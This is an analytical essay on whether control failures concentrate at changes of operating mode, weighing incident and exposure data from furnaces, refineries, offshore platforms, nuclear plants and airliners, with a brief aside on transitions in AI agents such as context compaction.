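# Failures of Automated Control at Changes of Operating Mode, from Industrial Plants to AI Systems

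## What is a change of operating mode, and how would we know that failures concentrate there?

An operating mode is a distinct way of running a system, with its own rules, limits and active controls. An oil refinery has modes for starting up, for normal production and for an emergency stop; an autopilot has one mode for climbing and another for holding height. A transition is the period in which a system passes from one operating mode, controller or version to another. Steady running is operation within one mode, with conditions roughly constant and inside normal limits. Safety engineers often say that automated systems fail mostly in transitions and seldom in steady running. If they are right, inspectors, trainers and testers should spend much of their effort on transitions, which make up a small part of a system's life. The claim is hard to check because accident records often aren't matched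 by records of the hours spent in each mode.

### Lighting a furnace

A gas or oil burner is a small system that shows most of what a change of operating mode involves. Its controller (the person or device that directs what the equipment does next) is usually an automatic unit called a flame safeguard. *Using a flame safeguard control*, a trade article in Plumbing & Mechanical, describes the startup sequence. When heat is needed, the controller starts a fan, and a sensor, usually a pressure switch, confirms that air is moving. The fan then runs for thirty seconds to several minutes, long enough to change the air in the combustion chamber four times and carry off unburnt fuel. After this purge, the controller lights the pilot, a small flame, and checks that it is burning. It then lights the main burner, and from then on other controls adjust fuel and air to match the heat required. This steady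 running can last for days.

The purge clears out any fuel that has collected in a cold furnace. A furnace explosion is usually the sudden burning of gas, vapour or dust that has built up inside the boiler, according to the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Furnace Explosions*. A healthy main flame burns fuel as it arrives, but before lighting there is no flame, so fuel from a leaking valve can fill the chamber. The department tells operators to purge every time before they light the first burner, and never to bypass the limit controls.

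The pressure switch on the fan is part of an interlock, an automatic device that blocks an action or stops equipment when conditions are unsafe. Here, it prevents ignition when there is no airflow. In the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, an interlock system also detects steps in the wrong order, which matters during ignition. The right response to a given reading also changes during the sequence. A missing flame is normal before the pilot lights, but a minute later it is an emergency and the fuel valve has to close.

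That change of response is a good test of whether the mode has changed. Engineers disagree about how a "mode" differs from a "state". In the strict mathematical sense, a furnace at 700 degrees is in a different state from the same furnace at 701, but its mode is the same because the controls treat both temperatures alike. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as the system's "manner of behavior", and a human or machine controller supplies the input that triggers the change to another mode. One machine is in one mode at a time, but a complex system has many subsystems with modes of their own, so describing its condition means listing the mode of each one. Ten subsystems with three modes each allow 59,049 combinations in theory.

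Startup can reasonably be classed as a mode or as a transition between modes. AIChE's *Operating Mode*, an entry in the same glossary, lists start-up as a mode beside normal operation, shutdown and maintenance. The conference paper *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020) treats it as the time between two operating states. Lighting a furnace, for example, has its own rules and interlocks, but it also takes the furnace from cold to running. A count of failures should group startup hours with transitions rather than with steady running.

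### Kinds of transition

The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a startup as a planned series of steps from idle to normal operation, and a shutdown as the reverse. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* distinguishes ten start-up and shut-down modes, partly because an emergency stop can damage equipment or leave it in a different safe condition than an ordinary stop would. The next startup then begins from a condition that the usual procedure may not cover.

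In equipment switching, operators bring in a spare pump and take out the running one, or move a load from one power supply to another, while the process keeps running. In an automatic mode change, the automation switches modes when a preset condition is met, and the people in charge may not notice. Mode awareness is their knowledge of which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what the next transition will bring.

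A fallback is a simpler or safer mode that a system enters when its normal mode can no longer be trusted. *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, from CCPS, the chemical industry's main safety body, describes one route to such a mode, an emergency shutdown system that overrides the ordinary controls once conditions cross a set limit. A handover passes control or unfinished work from one controller, person or model to another, as at a change of shift. A new software version can change how a machine behaves without changing how it looks to its users.

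Releases and handovers also occur in artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in response to its input. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, email or a browser. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long job, the surrounding software may replace the earlier history with a summary, which engineers call context compaction. We would need data to know whether any of these changes is as risky as relighting a furnace. Hours may also be the wrong unit for an agent, since it can take a hundred steps in the time a person takes to read one.

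### Counting failures against exposure

A hypothetical plant has 10 incidents in a year, 6 during 8,000 hours of steady running and 4 during 400 hours of transitions. It spends less than 5 per cent of its time in transitions, but 40 per cent of its incidents happen there, which fits the engineers' saying. A reader who only counted the incidents in the accident log might conclude that the saying is wrong, because most of them happened in steady running.

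The missing piece is exposure: the time spent in a mode, or the number of transitions made, against which one counts failures. Dividing by it gives a rate, and dividing one rate by the other gives the rate ratio:

rate ratio = (transition failures ÷ transition exposure) ÷ (steady failures ÷ steady exposure)

For the invented plant, the ratio is (4 ÷ 400) ÷ (6 ÷ 8,000) = 0.01 ÷ 0.00075, or about 13, so incidents were about 13 times as frequent per hour of transition as per hour of steady running. A ratio of 1 would mean the two rates were equal.

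The measure comes from epidemiology. The textbook chapter *Measures of Association* gives an example from Alaskan cruise ships, where there were 11.6 infirmary visits for respiratory illness per 1,000 tourists per week in the summer of 1998, against 5.3 the year before, a ratio of 2.2. Epidemiologists use "exposure" for the suspected cause, such as smoking, while safety engineers use it for something closer to the "person-years at risk" in the ERIC Notebook (2015), a teaching sheet from the University of North Carolina.

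Suppose the plant made 20 transitions that year, each lasting 20 hours. Its rate per transition was then 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 incidents. Which figure to use depends on the decision. A safety director working out where incidents could be prevented should use the share of incidents that occur in transitions, because even perfect transitions would leave 6 of the 10 incidents. A supervisor deciding when to let contractors on site needs the hourly rate. A manager deciding whether to stop the plant for a small repair needs the rate per transition. At 0.2 incidents, one transition carries as much risk as about 267 hours of steady running, and stopping and restarting the plant takes two transitions.

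People often confuse the share of incidents that occur during mode changes with a rate ratio. The CSB cites a study in which half of refinery incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. That is a share, and converting it to a rate ratio requires the hours spent in those events and in the rest of operation.

Some industries do record both kinds of exposure. US nuclear plants keep emergency generators, mostly diesels, on standby for power cuts. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, counts failures to start, and failures to take up the load and run, per demand; failures after the first hour of operation he counts per hour of running. This makes sense, as a start is over so quickly that an hourly rate for it would mean little. Adding up the yearly figures for 2015 to 2024 in Ma (2025), in *System Study*, gives this:

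| Failure | Number | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To start | 85 | 39,194 starts | 2.2 per 1,000 starts |
| To take up load and run | 88 | 34,094 demands | 2.6 per 1,000 demands |
| To keep running | 86 | 74,826 hours | 1.1 per 1,000 hours |

The three shares are practically identical. But if each load-and-run demand covers about an hour, the generators failed a little over twice as often in that hour as in a later one. That difference is real, but much smaller than anyone would expect from the saying. The ratio can't include the start failures unless someone decides how long a start lasts.

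Small numbers also make the comparison uncertain. With 4 incidents against 6, the invented plant's ratio of 13 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 56, even on the generous assumption that incidents happen independently of one another. We can be fairly confident that transitions were worse there, but not about how much worse. A handful of good transitions is also weak evidence that transitions are safe. Technical Safety BC's *Hard Light Off Results in Small Explosion in Boiler*, an accident report from British Columbia, describes a technician who adjusted a boiler that kept locking out and then watched it through three cycles. On the fourth, it lit so violently that it damaged itself and its venting.

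The ratio also depends on when a transition is taken to end. In one of the three cases in the CSB's digest of startup and shutdown accidents, a vessel of hot plastic burst open 12 hours after an attempted startup. In another, a distillation column exploded five weeks after its shutdown, because steam had been leaking through manual valves and heating the chemical left inside. These can reasonably be counted as transition accidents, since the shutdown or failed startup set up the hazard, but then the hours after a transition must be counted as transition time too. Suppose one of the invented plant's 6 steady incidents came shortly after a startup. If an analyst reclassifies it as a transition incident, the ratio rises from 13 to 20. If the analyst also reclassifies the 12 hours after each of the 20 transitions, the ratio falls to 12.

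### Three explanations for a cluster

Even with a rate ratio well above 1, an engineer would still not know what to fix. *Furnace Explosion* (2021), a one-page learning sheet from the European Process Safety Centre (EPSC), describes an accident that fits three different accounts. A refinery unit's hot-oil furnace had tripped (shut down automatically). Its gas feed valve closed very slowly, so gas built up in the firebox. Operators tried to relight the furnace with a torch and worked the gas valves locally, which bypassed the system that would have ensured a purge. At the third attempt the firebox exploded, killing two people.

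Perhaps the switching itself causes such failures. Relighting a burner brings fuel and a source of ignition together, and a mistake in the order or timing is enough to cause one. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, describes a case in which repeated attempts to relight make things worse. A plugged oil tip puts out the flame, and the operator tries to relight it without looking for the cause. Each attempt sprays more oil onto the hot furnace floor, until the pilot ignites the vapour.

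A transition can also expose a fault that was already there. A valve that closes too slowly does no harm while the furnace runs, because it only has to stay open, so the fault could go unnoticed for months before a trip revealed it. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* gives this some support. It draws on more than fifty startup and shutdown incidents and identifies protective equipment that failed because of poor inspection and maintenance, as well as inadequate readiness reviews before restarts. But it covers only transition incidents, so it cannot show whether neglected equipment does as much damage in steady running.

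The phase may instead just have thinner safety margins. On this view, the danger comes from the conditions during the phase rather than from the change of mode. A furnace with gas in it, no flame, no purge and a person standing at the burner is dangerous for as long as it stays that way. At one boiler plant OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, found a flame monitor that did not work and workers who lit the pilots with a glove soaked in alcohol. Those conditions made any small leak more likely to hurt someone.

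These accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose all 4 transition incidents at the invented plant had the same explanation, and the managers then tried one of two reforms. The table shows how many transition incidents to expect in the following year.

| If the explanation is | 10 transitions of 20 hours | 20 transitions of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The switching itself | 2 | 4 |
| A fault already there | 4 | 4 |
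| Thinner margins | 2 | 2 |

The middle row is surprising. If valves go bad at a steady pace and only a transition reveals a bad one, halving the number of transitions leaves twice as many bad valves to be revealed at each. The rate per transition doubles and the yearly total stays the same, so avoiding transitions would not help, though testing the valves between them would.

Real plants are more complicated than this. Operators who hurry a startup to save hours may make new mistakes, and some faults also appear in steady running. Accidents also tend to have more than one cause. The refinery explosion required a slow valve, a bypassed purge and a torch, and the two operators would probably have lived if any one of them had been absent. If an accident database records only one cause per event, the choice of cause can make any of the three explanations look stronger than it is.

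## Do refineries, chemical plants and reactors fail more often outside steady running?

Accidents that begin with an operating mistake are heavily concentrated outside steady running. Accidents in which a pipe corrodes through happen mostly during normal operation, although startups trigger some of them. The commonly quoted figures combine both kinds of accident and depend on rough guesses about how long plants spend in each mode.

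### Where "five times" comes from

The best-known figure, from the CSB's 2018 digest of startup and shutdown accidents, is that process safety incidents (fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material) happen five times as often during startup as during normal operation. EPA, the US environmental regulator, relies on the digest in its 2021 warning to plant owners, *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup*. The digest cites a 1995 CCPS handbook, which cites a list of the industry's largest property losses (14th edition, 1992) published by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The figure is therefore based on accidents from 1992 or earlier.

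Krembs and Connolly (1990), two consultants at the firm that published the list, analysed its twelfth edition in *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*. They looked at the 150 largest losses of the thirty years to January 1989. In 36 of them (24 per cent), the plant was starting up, shutting down or under maintenance. They thought this noteworthy because plants run normally most of the time, and gave the example of a unit that runs for three years and then stops for a few weeks. They gave no separate figure for startup and had no count of the hours plants spent in each mode.

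Numbers like these can produce the "five times" figure. If plants spent 6 per cent of their time outside normal operation, 24 per cent of losses would mean a rate ratio of 5. CCPS may have done a similar calculation with the later edition, though that is a guess. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed share of time. A four-week stop every three years is 2.5 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 12, while 10 per cent gives less than 3.

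The CSB also reports, again from CCPS, that most incidents occur during startup, even though startup is a small part of a plant's life. This conflicts with the claim that incidents are five times as frequent during startup, if that is an hourly rate, because startup would then have to take up more than a sixth of the time, or two months a year, to account for most incidents. "Five times" may instead mean five startup losses for every loss in normal operation, but that would put 83 per cent of losses in startup, and Krembs and Connolly found only 24 per cent in startup, shutdown and maintenance combined.

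The agency's own casework doesn't show a majority either. CSB's *After Katrina* (2005), a bulletin for plants restarting after the hurricane, covers the 38 significant incidents the agency had investigated since 1998. Three of them, or 8 per cent, happened during the startup of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Some others happened during the startup of batch processes, which make one load of product at a time, but the bulletin gives no number. The CSB chooses which accidents to investigate, so 8 per cent isn't a fair estimate for the industry.

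### Half of incidents in a tenth of the time

The CSB's other figure, half of refinery incidents, comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in the magazine Chemical Processing about reviewing operating procedures. In it, two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, write that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 per cent of its time in transient operations but has at least half of its incidents then. Incidents would therefore be at least nine times as frequent per hour in transient operations as at other times ((50 ÷ 10) ÷ (50 ÷ 90) = 9). Ostrowski and Keim cite three 1998 articles by a consultant, I. M. Duguid.

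Duguid kept adding to the database behind those articles. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) covers 1,000 major incidents, and in 45 per cent of them the plant was not in normal operation. The share was 37 per cent for 1940 to 1969, 50 per cent for the 1970s, and between 42 and 47 per cent in each later period. Yet in the same paper Duguid recommends teaching operators that "over half" of all incidents occur during shutdown, startup, maintenance and abnormal operations. The difference between 45 and 50 per cent is small, but it changes the ratio of incident rates. If plants spend 10 per cent of their time outside normal operation, a 45 per cent share of incidents makes the rate there about 7 times the rate in normal operation, and a 37 per cent share makes it about 5 times. The database records the plant's mode but not the hours spent in each mode, so the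 10 per cent can't have come from the incident records.

The definition of "transient" is a bigger problem. Ostrowski and Keim's definition in Chemical Processing includes startups, shutdowns and unusual equipment arrangements, but also operation beyond the point where routine corrections work, and even loss of containment (an escape of material). A pipe that burst during steady running would therefore put the plant into transient operation, and nearly every serious incident would count as transient. Duguid's figure of 45 per cent is too low for that definition, so the incident count probably uses a narrower one.

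### Three-quarters in a twentieth, or a hundredth

The most extreme version of the claim is that about 75 per cent of major accidents happen in the 1 to 5 per cent of the time that a plant spends in non-routine operation. The accident rate would then be 57 times the rate in routine operation if the share of time is 5 per cent, and 297 times if it is 1 per cent. Bridges and Clark (2011) are more cautious in the full conference paper behind the claim, *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*. They put about 70 per cent of major accidents in 5 per cent of the time or less, and conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during startup, shutdown or online maintenance.

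Bridges and Clark, who are safety consultants, give three estimates of the share of accidents that happen in non-routine operation. An older study found 60 to 75 per cent for 1970 to 1989, and a poll of more than 50 of their clients gave 70 per cent. They also list 47 major accidents from 1987 to 2010, of which 31, or 66 per cent, happened in non-routine operation. If plants spend 5 per cent of their time in non-routine operation, the accidents on this list were about 37 times as frequent per hour then as in routine operation.

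But their 5 per cent is the time that continuous plants are shut down, and eight of the 31 accidents happened during online maintenance, which workers do while the plant is running. Without those eight, the ratio falls to 27. For startups, the ratio could be too low, because a plant that is shut down mostly sits cold while people repair it, and startup takes up only part of the stop. If startups took 1 per cent of the time and normal operation 95 per cent, the 13 startup accidents and 16 accidents in normal operation would give a ratio of 77.

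Bridges and Clark call their list a random selection, though it contains many of the most famous accidents of the period, such as Piper Alpha and Texas City. They class the distillation column explosion, which happened five weeks after the column was shut down, as normal operation, though the CSB uses it as an example of a shutdown accident. They also class a 2004 refinery fire as normal operation, although workers were switching pumps at the time. AIChE's *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures (Hazard evaluation of non-routine operating modes)*, an advertisement for a training course, puts 45 per cent of major accidents in startup and 30 per cent in shutdown and online maintenance. Startup accounts for 28 per cent of the 47 accidents on Bridges and Clark's list.

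| Claim | Share of incidents | Share of time | Implied rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five times", for startup | not given | not given | 5 |
| Half of incidents, for transient operations | at least 50% | under 10% | at least 9 |
| Three-quarters, for non-routine operations | about 75% | 5% | 57 |
| The same | about 75% | 1% | 297 |

The highest ratio is about sixty times the lowest. Some of that gap arises because some claims cover startup alone, while others add upsets or maintenance. Most of the rest comes from differences in how much time plants are assumed to spend outside normal operation. Lowering that share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the ratio by five for the same number of accidents. These figures therefore can't be used to work out how much more dangerous transitions are per hour. They are still some evidence that transitions are more dangerous, because a plant would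 have to spend a quarter of its life outside normal operation to bring even Krembs and Connolly's 24 per cent down to a ratio of 1.

### One hundred large losses

The most useful count is by two insurance engineers, Jarvis and Goddard (2017). *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses in the Onshore Oil* covers 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, about half of them at refineries. Each cost more than 50 million dollars in damage and lost business, and the largest cost 1.5 billion. The engineers left out natural disasters, and they warn against treating the work as a detailed statistical analysis. The count might also omit accidents that killed people without doing expensive damage.

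They began by separating out "mechanical integrity failures", in which the pipe, vessel or joint holding the material gave way because of something like corrosion, a bad weld or poor bolting. Then they assigned each loss to one of four operating modes. They published the results as percentages of each group, from which it is easy to recover the numbers:

| Mode at the time of the loss | Integrity failures | Other losses | All |
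|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Planned but non-routine or infrequent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

Normal operation accounts for 72 per cent of the integrity failures and 9 per cent of the other losses. Pipes corrode whatever the operators are doing, and since plants spend most of their hours in normal operation, most corroded pipes burst then. The other losses mostly happen when somebody does something, such as open a valve, light a furnace or take a pump apart, and people do less of that when a plant is running steadily.

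Jarvis and Goddard had no figures for the hours plants spent in each mode, but both kinds of loss come from the same plants, so the hours cancel out when the two are compared. Of the integrity failures, 8 happened in planned non-routine work and 31 in normal operation, a ratio of 0.26 to 1. Of the other losses, 22 happened in non-routine work and 5 in normal operation, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. The rate ratio, meaning the hourly rate of loss in non-routine work divided by the rate in normal operation, was therefore 17 times as high for other losses as for integrity failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 59, because so few of the other losses happened in normal operation. If non-routine work took a tenth as many hours as normal operation, the rate ratios would be 44 for other losses and 2.6 for integrity failures.

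All 8 of the integrity failures in non-routine work happened during startup, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed during steady running. The hidden-fault explanation therefore covers 8 of the 19 startup losses in the study. For startup losses in general, the engineers blame procedures that operators didn't follow, missing checklists, poor communication at shift changes, and too few staff. Several furnace losses, for example, involved fuel gas valves that operators had to work by hand in the right order.

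The rest of the planned non-routine group consists of 9 losses during equipment switching and 2 others. There were no losses during planned shutdowns. If startups and planned shutdowns were equally dangerous, and plants made only half as many planned shutdowns as startups because some stops are emergencies, the chance of seeing 19 startup losses and no planned shutdown losses would be about 1 in 2,200. Planned shutdowns may be safer partly because they take heat, pressure and fuel out of a plant, while startups put them in. Some planned shutdowns that went wrong may also have been recorded as "abnormal". Still, "startup and shutdown" is a poor category if nearly all the large losses in it happen during startup.

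### When an upset counts as a transition

Jarvis and Goddard group the planned non-routine losses with the abnormal ones as "transient". These transient losses make up more than 60 per cent of the 57 other losses, and Jarvis and Goddard describe a strong relationship between non-normal operation and major losses. Some of that relationship comes from the definitions. "Normal" means steady conditions within normal limits, and "abnormal" includes upsets and operation outside safe limits. A reactor that overheats leaves its safe limits before it explodes, so the loss can't be classed as normal, even if the reactor had been running steadily for a year and nobody had changed anything.

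The definition of an integrity failure strengthens the effect because it excludes failures caused by operation outside safe limits. If a pipe bursts because the pressure went too high, the loss goes into the other group, where it can't count as normal. The 9 per cent is therefore lower than it would be if the engineers had classified each plant by what it was doing an hour before the trouble started.

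Jarvis and Goddard list the 17 abnormal losses, which shows how much this matters. Eight followed an unplanned event: four power failures, two equipment trips, a loss of steam and a loss of cooling water. These can reasonably count as transitions, since the plant had to go from normal operation to some kind of emergency state. The other nine were blockages, excursions beyond safe limits and unspecified situations, where it is much less clear that the operating mode had changed. Counting those nine as normal operation splits the 100 losses into 45 normal, 38 transitions and 17 maintenance. Counting all 17 abnormal losses that way makes the split 53, 30 and 17.

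So between 30 and 47 per cent of large losses occur in transitions, depending on how upsets are classified. The circularity inflates the higher figure, but even 30 per cent is far more than the share of its time that a continuous plant is likely to spend on planned startups and equipment switching.

A failure can also cause a shutdown. Krembs and Connolly note that in some of the losses they studied, operators had already spotted a leak or a mechanical problem and were shutting the plant down when it turned into a disaster. These count as losses outside normal operation, even though the failure came first. A plant whose operators shut down at the first sign of trouble would probably be safer than one whose operators carried on, but it would have more accidents recorded as happening during shutdown.

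*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reviewed 140 major losses from 1996 to 2021, but its opening percentages come from the 2016 analysis of the original 100. In that analysis, 57 per cent of losses were "operations-related", and more than 90 per cent of those happened during transient operations (63 per cent) or maintenance. Clarke gives no breakdown for the newer losses, so the paper doesn't replicate the earlier result on a larger sample. Clarke also overstates that result by attributing the "vast percentage of losses" to transient operations, which accounted for 47 of the original 100, including upsets.

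One of its cases is hard to classify. In 2004, at a plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, a worker cleaning one reactor apparently went to another by mistake and opened a valve on it, and five people died in the explosion. Bridges and Clark file the accident under cleaning during a shutdown, although the reactor that released the gas was running normally. The other case, at Geismar in Louisiana, is easier to classify because workers were swapping one heat exchanger for another.

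### Five thousand offshore leaks

Lists of very large losses are short, and the most dramatic accidents may not be typical. Britain has a much longer record of smaller ones, because operators of its offshore platforms have reported leaks of oil and gas to the safety regulator since 1992. Bain (2021), in *Trends in the Causes of Hydrocarbon Loss of Containment Accidents*, analysed 5,101 leaks up to the end of 2019. Normal production accounted for 54 per cent and startup or shutdown for 22 per cent. The rest happened during maintenance, drilling, work on wells and other operations. (The paper's tables swap some of the labels, so the number of maintenance leaks is either 344 or 422.)

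Bain points out that the database does not record how long platforms spent in each mode, so nobody can calculate how much more frequent leaks were outside normal production. But he considers it clear that they were more frequent, and the counts support this. There were 1,116 leaks during startup and shutdown and 2,756 during normal production, so the hourly rates would be equal only if platforms spent 40 per cent as long starting up and shutting down as they did producing. If they spent 5 per cent of the time in startup and shutdown and 90 per cent in production, the hourly leak rate would be about 7 times as high in startup and shutdown.

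The causes follow the same pattern as in the large onshore losses, though less sharply. Investigators attributed 454 leaks in startup and shutdown and 1,623 in normal production only to design or equipment, a ratio of 0.28 to 1. Leaks with only operational or procedural causes numbered 358 and 398, or 0.90 to 1. The unknown hours cancel out again, and the rate ratio for operational leaks is about 3 times the one for equipment leaks, compared with 17 times in the onshore losses. The offshore figure is much more precise because it comes from thousands of leaks. It also avoids most of the circularity, because these categories don't depend on whether the plant had left its safe limits. One would expect a smaller effect without the circularity, but the two comparisons differ in other ways too, so the gap between 3 and 17 doesn't measure it.

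Leaks outside normal production also tend to come from larger holes. About 36 per cent of the holes in maintenance leaks were wider than 10 millimetres, compared with 12 per cent in normal production. Large holes were also more common in startup and shutdown leaks than in production leaks, but the share of holes over 100 millimetres was about the same in both, at 1 to 1.5 per cent.

Startup and shutdown leaks were more likely than leaks in normal production to come from large holes, but they were no more likely to be major. The regulator grades each leak by how fast material escaped and how much there was. It graded 3.9 per cent of startup and shutdown leaks as major, against 4.4 per cent in normal production. Bain partly explains why large holes don't always cause major leaks during maintenance. Workers sometimes open equipment that they have almost emptied, so only a little gas escapes.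 The danger to people is harder to judge from these grades, because more people are nearby during a startup or a repair than during normal production.

### A study that found the opposite

*Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* (2022) covers 100 significant incidents in seven industries and reports that 75 per cent of them happened during routine operation, which appears to contradict the evidence above. It also covers human losses, which the insurers' studies leave out. Seventy of the incidents caused deaths or injuries, and 3,363 people died.

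The study's categories explain most of the contradiction. It sorts incidents by stage of a plant's life, from commissioning through operation and maintenance to decommissioning. A startup after a power cut, or a switch from one pump to another, could easily be counted under operation because no other category fits better. Maintenance accounts for 22 per cent of the incidents, and according to the study the vast majority of those happened during shutdown and startup. That is nearly a fifth of all incidents, close to the 22 per cent for startup and shutdown offshore and not far from Krembs and Connolly's 24 per cent. Equipment failure was the immediate cause of 60 per cent of the operation incidents, which also fits the insurers' finding that pipes and vessels fail mainly during steady running.

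The study is still useful, because a company that put all its safety effort into startups would miss most of the incidents on this list, as well as 36 to 53 of the 100 large losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied.

### Reactors

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare to count, so nuclear engineers calculate the risk instead. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power, and the pumps, valves and human actions that would have to fail before the fuel overheated. They combine the probabilities into a core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. They can repeat the calculation for each state of the plant, using the equipment that would be available in that state.

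In the early 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored two studies of reactors at low power or shut down. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied Surry, in Virginia (NUREG/CR-6144), and Sandia National Laboratories studied Grand Gulf, in Mississippi (NUREG/CR-6143). A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so pumps have to keep moving water past the fuel. The Surry study concentrated on mid-loop operation, in which operators drain the cooling system until the main pipes are about half full so that workers can get into the steam generators. This leaves little water to spare, and the pumps can suck in air and stop cooling the fuel.

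The Surry analysts calculated that the frequency of core damage from equipment failures and human errors was about 5 in a million per year in mid-loop operation and about 40 in a million per year at full power. At Grand Gulf, the figures were about 2 in a million for one stage of cold shutdown and 4 in a million for full power. The risk per year was therefore higher at full power, by a factor of about eight at Surry and two at Grand Gulf.

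Per hour, the risk is probably higher in the shutdown state than at power. Suppose each reactor ran at power for 7,500 hours a year and spent 250 hours in the shutdown state, a ratio of 30 to 1. At Surry, the hourly risk would then be about 4 times as high in the shutdown state as at power (30 ÷ 8), and at Grand Gulf it would be 15 times as high (30 ÷ 2). The hourly risks at Surry would be equal only if the reactor spent about 39 days a year in mid-loop operation.

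The accuracy of these model results depends on analysts' estimates of how often people make mistakes in unusual conditions. The results also describe the risk of being in a shutdown state rather than the risk of moving into it. Mid-loop operation is dangerous for as long as the water is low, which fits the thin-margins explanation better than the idea that switching itself causes accidents. A core damage frequency also leaves out what happens after the core is damaged. During an outage, workers may have opened the containment building that normally holds in the radioactive material, although some of the most dangerous material has decayed by then.

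Chemical companies could also measure their hours in each mode, since the computers that control a plant usually record its operation. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, investigators used such records to reconstruct five years of startups on one unit. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reports that 18 of the 19 startups went outside the level or pressure limits, though an accident database would show just one failure.

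## Do aircraft accidents cluster at changes of flight phase, and is the autopilot's mode to blame?

Fatal airline accidents cluster heavily at takeoff and landing. Nearness to the ground explains more of this pattern than the autopilot's mode, which explains only a small part. Pilots miss many mode changes without harm, and fatal accidents are rare in the phases where an airliner changes mode often but is high up. Still, a few aircraft have crashed because the pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

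### Accidents by phase of flight

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers large commercial jets worldwide, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. It lists 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Two happened while aircraft were parked, taxiing or under tow. The table shows the other 29, and its last column divides each phase's fatal accident rate by the rate for cruise.

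| Phase | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Share of flight time | Rate compared with cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 5 | 177 | 1% | 95 |
| Initial climb | 2 | 17 | 1% | 38 |
| Climb with flaps up | 3 | 347 | 14% | 4 |
| Cruise | 3 | 68 | 57% | 1 |
| Descent | 1 | 71 | 11% | 1.7 |
| Initial approach | 0 | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| Final approach | 4 | 165 | 3% | 25 |
| Landing | 11 | 270 | 1% | 209 |

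Landing took up 1 per cent of the flight time but accounted for 35 per cent of the fatal accidents, while cruise took up 57 per cent of the time and accounted for 10 per cent of the accidents. Fatal accidents were therefore about 200 times as frequent per minute of landing as per minute of cruise.

The true ratio could be far from 200. With 11 accidents against 3, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 750. Boeing also rounds the time shares to whole percentages. If landing's share were 1.5 per cent instead of 1, the ratio would be about 140, and if it were 0.5 per cent, about 420. The shares are estimates for a 1.5-hour flight, but Boeing's totals for 2025 (78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures) average almost 2.4 hours per flight. If the extra time is all cruise, the ratio doubles.

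Pooling the phases gives a steadier figure. Takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing together had 22 fatal accidents in 6 per cent of the time, against 7 in the other 94 per cent. The rate per unit of time was therefore 49 times as high in those four phases, with an interval from 21 to 115. Even the low end is well above the "five times" quoted for refinery startups, and the aviation figure relies on much less guesswork about hours.

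Boeing leaves out hostile acts, such as sabotage and military action, and accidents whose cause is still undetermined. The second group includes the crash of Air India flight 171 just after takeoff in June 2025. Including it would make the cluster slightly stronger.

### Changing mode or being near the ground

Takeoff and landing are transitions between rolling and flying, but they are also the times when an aircraft moves fast with almost no height to spare. A cluster of accidents there therefore fits equally well with the idea that switching causes accidents and the idea that thinner safety margins do.

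Descent and initial approach help to separate the two. In these phases the aircraft leaves its cruising height, levels off, slows down and turns as controllers direct, and many of these steps need a new autopilot mode. Yet they take up 23 per cent of flight time and had 3 per cent of the fatal accidents, or one accident in ten years. Their combined rate was 0.8 times the rate in cruise. With so few accidents, the real ratio could be as high as 8, still far below the figure for landing.

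Crews do have trouble with the automation while descending and landing. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers that advised the FAA (the US aviation regulator), used reports from observers who rode in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observers rated the crew's handling of the automation as poor or marginal on about 12 per cent of flights during descent, approach and landing, compared with 10 per cent during takeoff and climb and 3 per cent before departure. If this trouble often led to fatal accidents, we would expect more of them during the descent and early approach.

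Boeing also lists all 36 accidents of 2025, including nonfatal ones. Sixteen happened on landing, and ten of those were tail strikes, in which the back of the aircraft scrapes the runway. Tail strikes happen only at a runway, so they would not occur in cruise even if modes changed often there. Only one of the 36 summaries mentions the autopilot. It describes a Boeing 787 in cruise that strayed from its altitude after the autopilot disconnected, seriously injuring one person. The summaries are only a line or two long, so they may omit other cases in which the automation contributed.

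Three of the 2025 accidents were fatal. A regional jet on approach to Washington collided with an army helicopter, a cargo 747 veered off the runway in Hong Kong and hit a vehicle, and a cargo MD-11 lost an engine just after leaving the ground at Louisville. The hidden-fault explanation could well fit the MD-11, since takeoff puts a heavy load on the parts that hold the engine to the wing. The other two look like cases of thin margins, since there was something to hit and little time or space to avoid it.

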